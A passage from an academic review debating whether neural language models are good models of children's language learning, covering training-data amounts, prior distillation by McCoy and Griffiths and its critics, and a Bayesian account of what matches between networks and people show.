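The critics also object that networks need far more language than children do. Bowers and Mitchell attribute both this and the networks' failure to exclude any languages to the lack of a universal grammar. Such a grammar would speed up children's learning and rule some languages out, so a learner without one should learn slowly and accept any language.

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 received four to five orders of magnitude more language input than children do. Estimates for children range from one hour to 3,300 hours of speech a year, depending on the community and on what researchers count as input. At 150 words a minute, that is 9,000 to about 30 million words a year.

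This problem is less severe in most of the experiments with altered languages, because the networks trained on 10 to 100 million words. That is roughly one to fourteen years of listening, by an estimate that Ármannsson and colleagues cite.

Networks can learn a good deal of grammar from the amount of language a child might hear. Millière reviews ten studies that used such amounts, and classes four as positive, five as moderately positive and one as negative. The negative one concerned yes-or-no questions, the standard example in arguments for innate knowledge. In the first BabyLM competition, the best model trained on 100 million words scored only about 3% below people on the BLiMP grammar benchmark.

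Results in other languages can be much worse. Ármannsson and colleagues tested leading models from 2024 on a rule of gender agreement inside Icelandic noun phrases. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and nearly all the others scored below chance. Children seem to have mastered the rule by the time they have heard about twenty million words, but the models had presumably been trained on far more Icelandic than that.

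Children also get a different kind of input from networks. They hear speech, mostly in situations they can see, from people who respond to what they say. Millière argues that some of these differences strengthen conclusions drawn from networks. If a network learns a rule without sight or conversation, a child who has both should be able to learn it too. A network's failure to learn a rule is much weaker evidence about children, because the missing input might have made learning possible.

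This reasoning works for abilities but not for preferences. Even if a text-only network learns one language more easily than another, a learner who can also see might not.

The kind of text a network is trained on can matter more than the amount. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found in 2023 that initial training on five million words of simpler language, such as speech to children, gave transformers a stronger preference for phrase-based rules than initial training on up to a billion words of Wikipedia or web text. Xu and colleagues trained their networks on Wikipedia, as did Ziv and colleagues, so these networks may have had a weaker preference for human-like grammar than if they had learned from the language children hear.

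Studies comparing the order in which children and networks learn parts of language have given mixed results. Millière reports that Linnea Evanson and colleagues trained 48 GPT-2 models, which mastered simple sentences, questions with words like *who*, and relative clauses in the same order as 54 children. Chemla and Nefdt caution that such a match could come from the text or from biases that engineers have selected. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues, also commenting on Futrell and Mahowald, describe a mismatch. Children produced first-person singular verb forms earlier and more accurately than second-person ones, although the second-person forms were very frequent in what they heard. A model trained on similar input followed the frequencies and produced the second-person forms first.

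### An attempt to build in a human-like bias

If missing biases explain why networks need so much text, adding the right bias should reduce the amount. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried this with an LSTM, and *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025. Their method takes a bias that researchers can write down exactly and tries to transfer it to a network by practice:

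1. A program generates small formal languages, sets of strings such as *ab*, *aabb* and *aaabbb*. It generates languages with short definitions more often, which gives it a bias towards simplicity.
2. A copy of the network trains on examples from one of these languages and then takes a test on other strings from it.
3. The researchers adjust the starting weights of the original network so that future copies will do better on such tests.
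4. They repeat this 25,000 times, with a new language each time.

The resulting network learned 56 test languages from a few examples much better than ordinary networks did, and about as well as a program that applies the simplicity bias directly. McCoy and Griffiths also report that it learned English quickly.

Bowers (2025), in *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, agrees that this result would be important if correct, because it would mean that language models can serve as models of children once they have something akin to a universal grammar. But Bowers argues that the simulations do not support the result, and the commentary with Mitchell adds that the method doesn't make networks much more data-efficient.

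*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) explains what may have gone wrong. A Bayesian prior counts against complicated hypotheses throughout learning. McCoy and Griffiths gave their network only a favourable starting point, and training can move it away from there. They stopped training on each test language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network kept improving on its training strings but got worse at predicting new ones.

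They also object to the score because it covered only the 25 most frequent strings. After 1,000 examples of the language that contains *ab*, *aabb* and so on, the network had a perfect score. The longest example had 16 *a*s. Well and colleagues tested the network on strings with up to 1,000 *a*s and found that it predicted the end correctly only up to 38. The Bayesian program had found the rule and would be right at any length. So the network could handle strings more than twice as long as any it had seen, but it had not learned to match the two counts in general. Well and colleagues ran these tests on one of the 40 published versions of the network.

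Bowers compares this bias to a universal grammar, whereas Futrell and Mahowald list it among domain-general biases towards building complex things from simple parts. The program's symbols could stand for notes or movements as easily as for words. If experts can't agree on how to classify a bias that someone wrote down explicitly, the sufficiency argument will be hard to settle for a transformer, whose biases aren't written down.

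### Changing networks until they match

Kallini and Potts propose a research programme based on such changes, including the shorter memory they suggest. Researchers would work out what biases a network has, look for designs, training texts or training tasks that better separate possible from impossible languages, and then repeat the process. The programme depends on explicit hypotheses that link some feature of the network to something in people. Kallini and Potts are encouraged by neuroscience, where networks have served as models of the retina.

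If researchers adjust a network until it struggles with impossible languages, they can't then treat the struggle as a discovery. Chemla and Nefdt make the same point about child development, arguing that a network tuned to learn things in the order that children do can no longer serve as evidence that the order is natural. Kallini and Potts also suggest that, as confidence in the networks grows, their behaviour might count as evidence about whether a doubtful language is possible. By then, the networks' results would partly reflect the opinions that went into the first list.

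A tuned network can still show that a particular limit, such as a short memory, would make impossible languages hard to learn, though not that a general learner would find them hard. Psychologists can then measure whether people with shorter memories have more trouble with the same languages. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers would also have to keep some clear cases out of the tuning and check whether the finished network classifies them correctly. Kallini and Potts do not include this check in their outline, and clear cases are scarce. Most of those available are shuffled texts, which would be hard to learn for networks of many different designs.

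### What a match is worth

A match between networks and people is evidence of a shared bias only to the extent that it would be less likely without one. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if the bias is shared) / (probability of the result if it is not)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Some invented numbers illustrate how much the choice of test affects what a match can show. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that networks and people share a given bias. The first test uses shuffled text. Almost any learner that pays attention to order will do worse on shuffled text, so a match is 80% likely if the bias is shared and 60% likely if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3, and a match raises the researcher's confidence that the bias is shared from 50% to 57%.

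The second test uses a subtle contrast, such as Hunter's pair of languages in which a marker follows either the fourth word or the end of the object. A match might be 80% likely with a shared bias and 20% likely without one. The ratio is 4, which raises confidence to 80%. It would take about five independent matches on the first test to raise confidence as much. Matches on five ways of shuffling English would not be independent, because a preference for nearby cues affects them all.

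The same numbers partly support the critics' view that only a network's successes with impossible languages count. With shuffled text, a mismatch has a probability of 20% if the bias is shared and 40% if it is not, so a mismatch halves the odds that the bias is shared, while a match raises them by only a third. A mismatch is therefore more informative in this test, but a match is still some evidence.

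Subtle contrasts are much weaker evidence when the materials are poor. If errors in an altered corpus made the original language look easier in half of all such experiments, whatever the network's biases, the probability of a match would rise from 80% to 90% with a shared bias and from 20% to 60% without one. The ratio of these probabilities would fall from 4 to 1.5, little better than for shuffled text. Xu and colleagues chose a subtle contrast, but parser errors in their corpora may have brought the ratio closer to 1.5 than to 4.

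If engineers have favoured designs that happen to suit English, that also makes a network more likely to match people's preferences without sharing their learning biases. This concern is much weaker for a preference among quantifiers that no engineer ever tested for.
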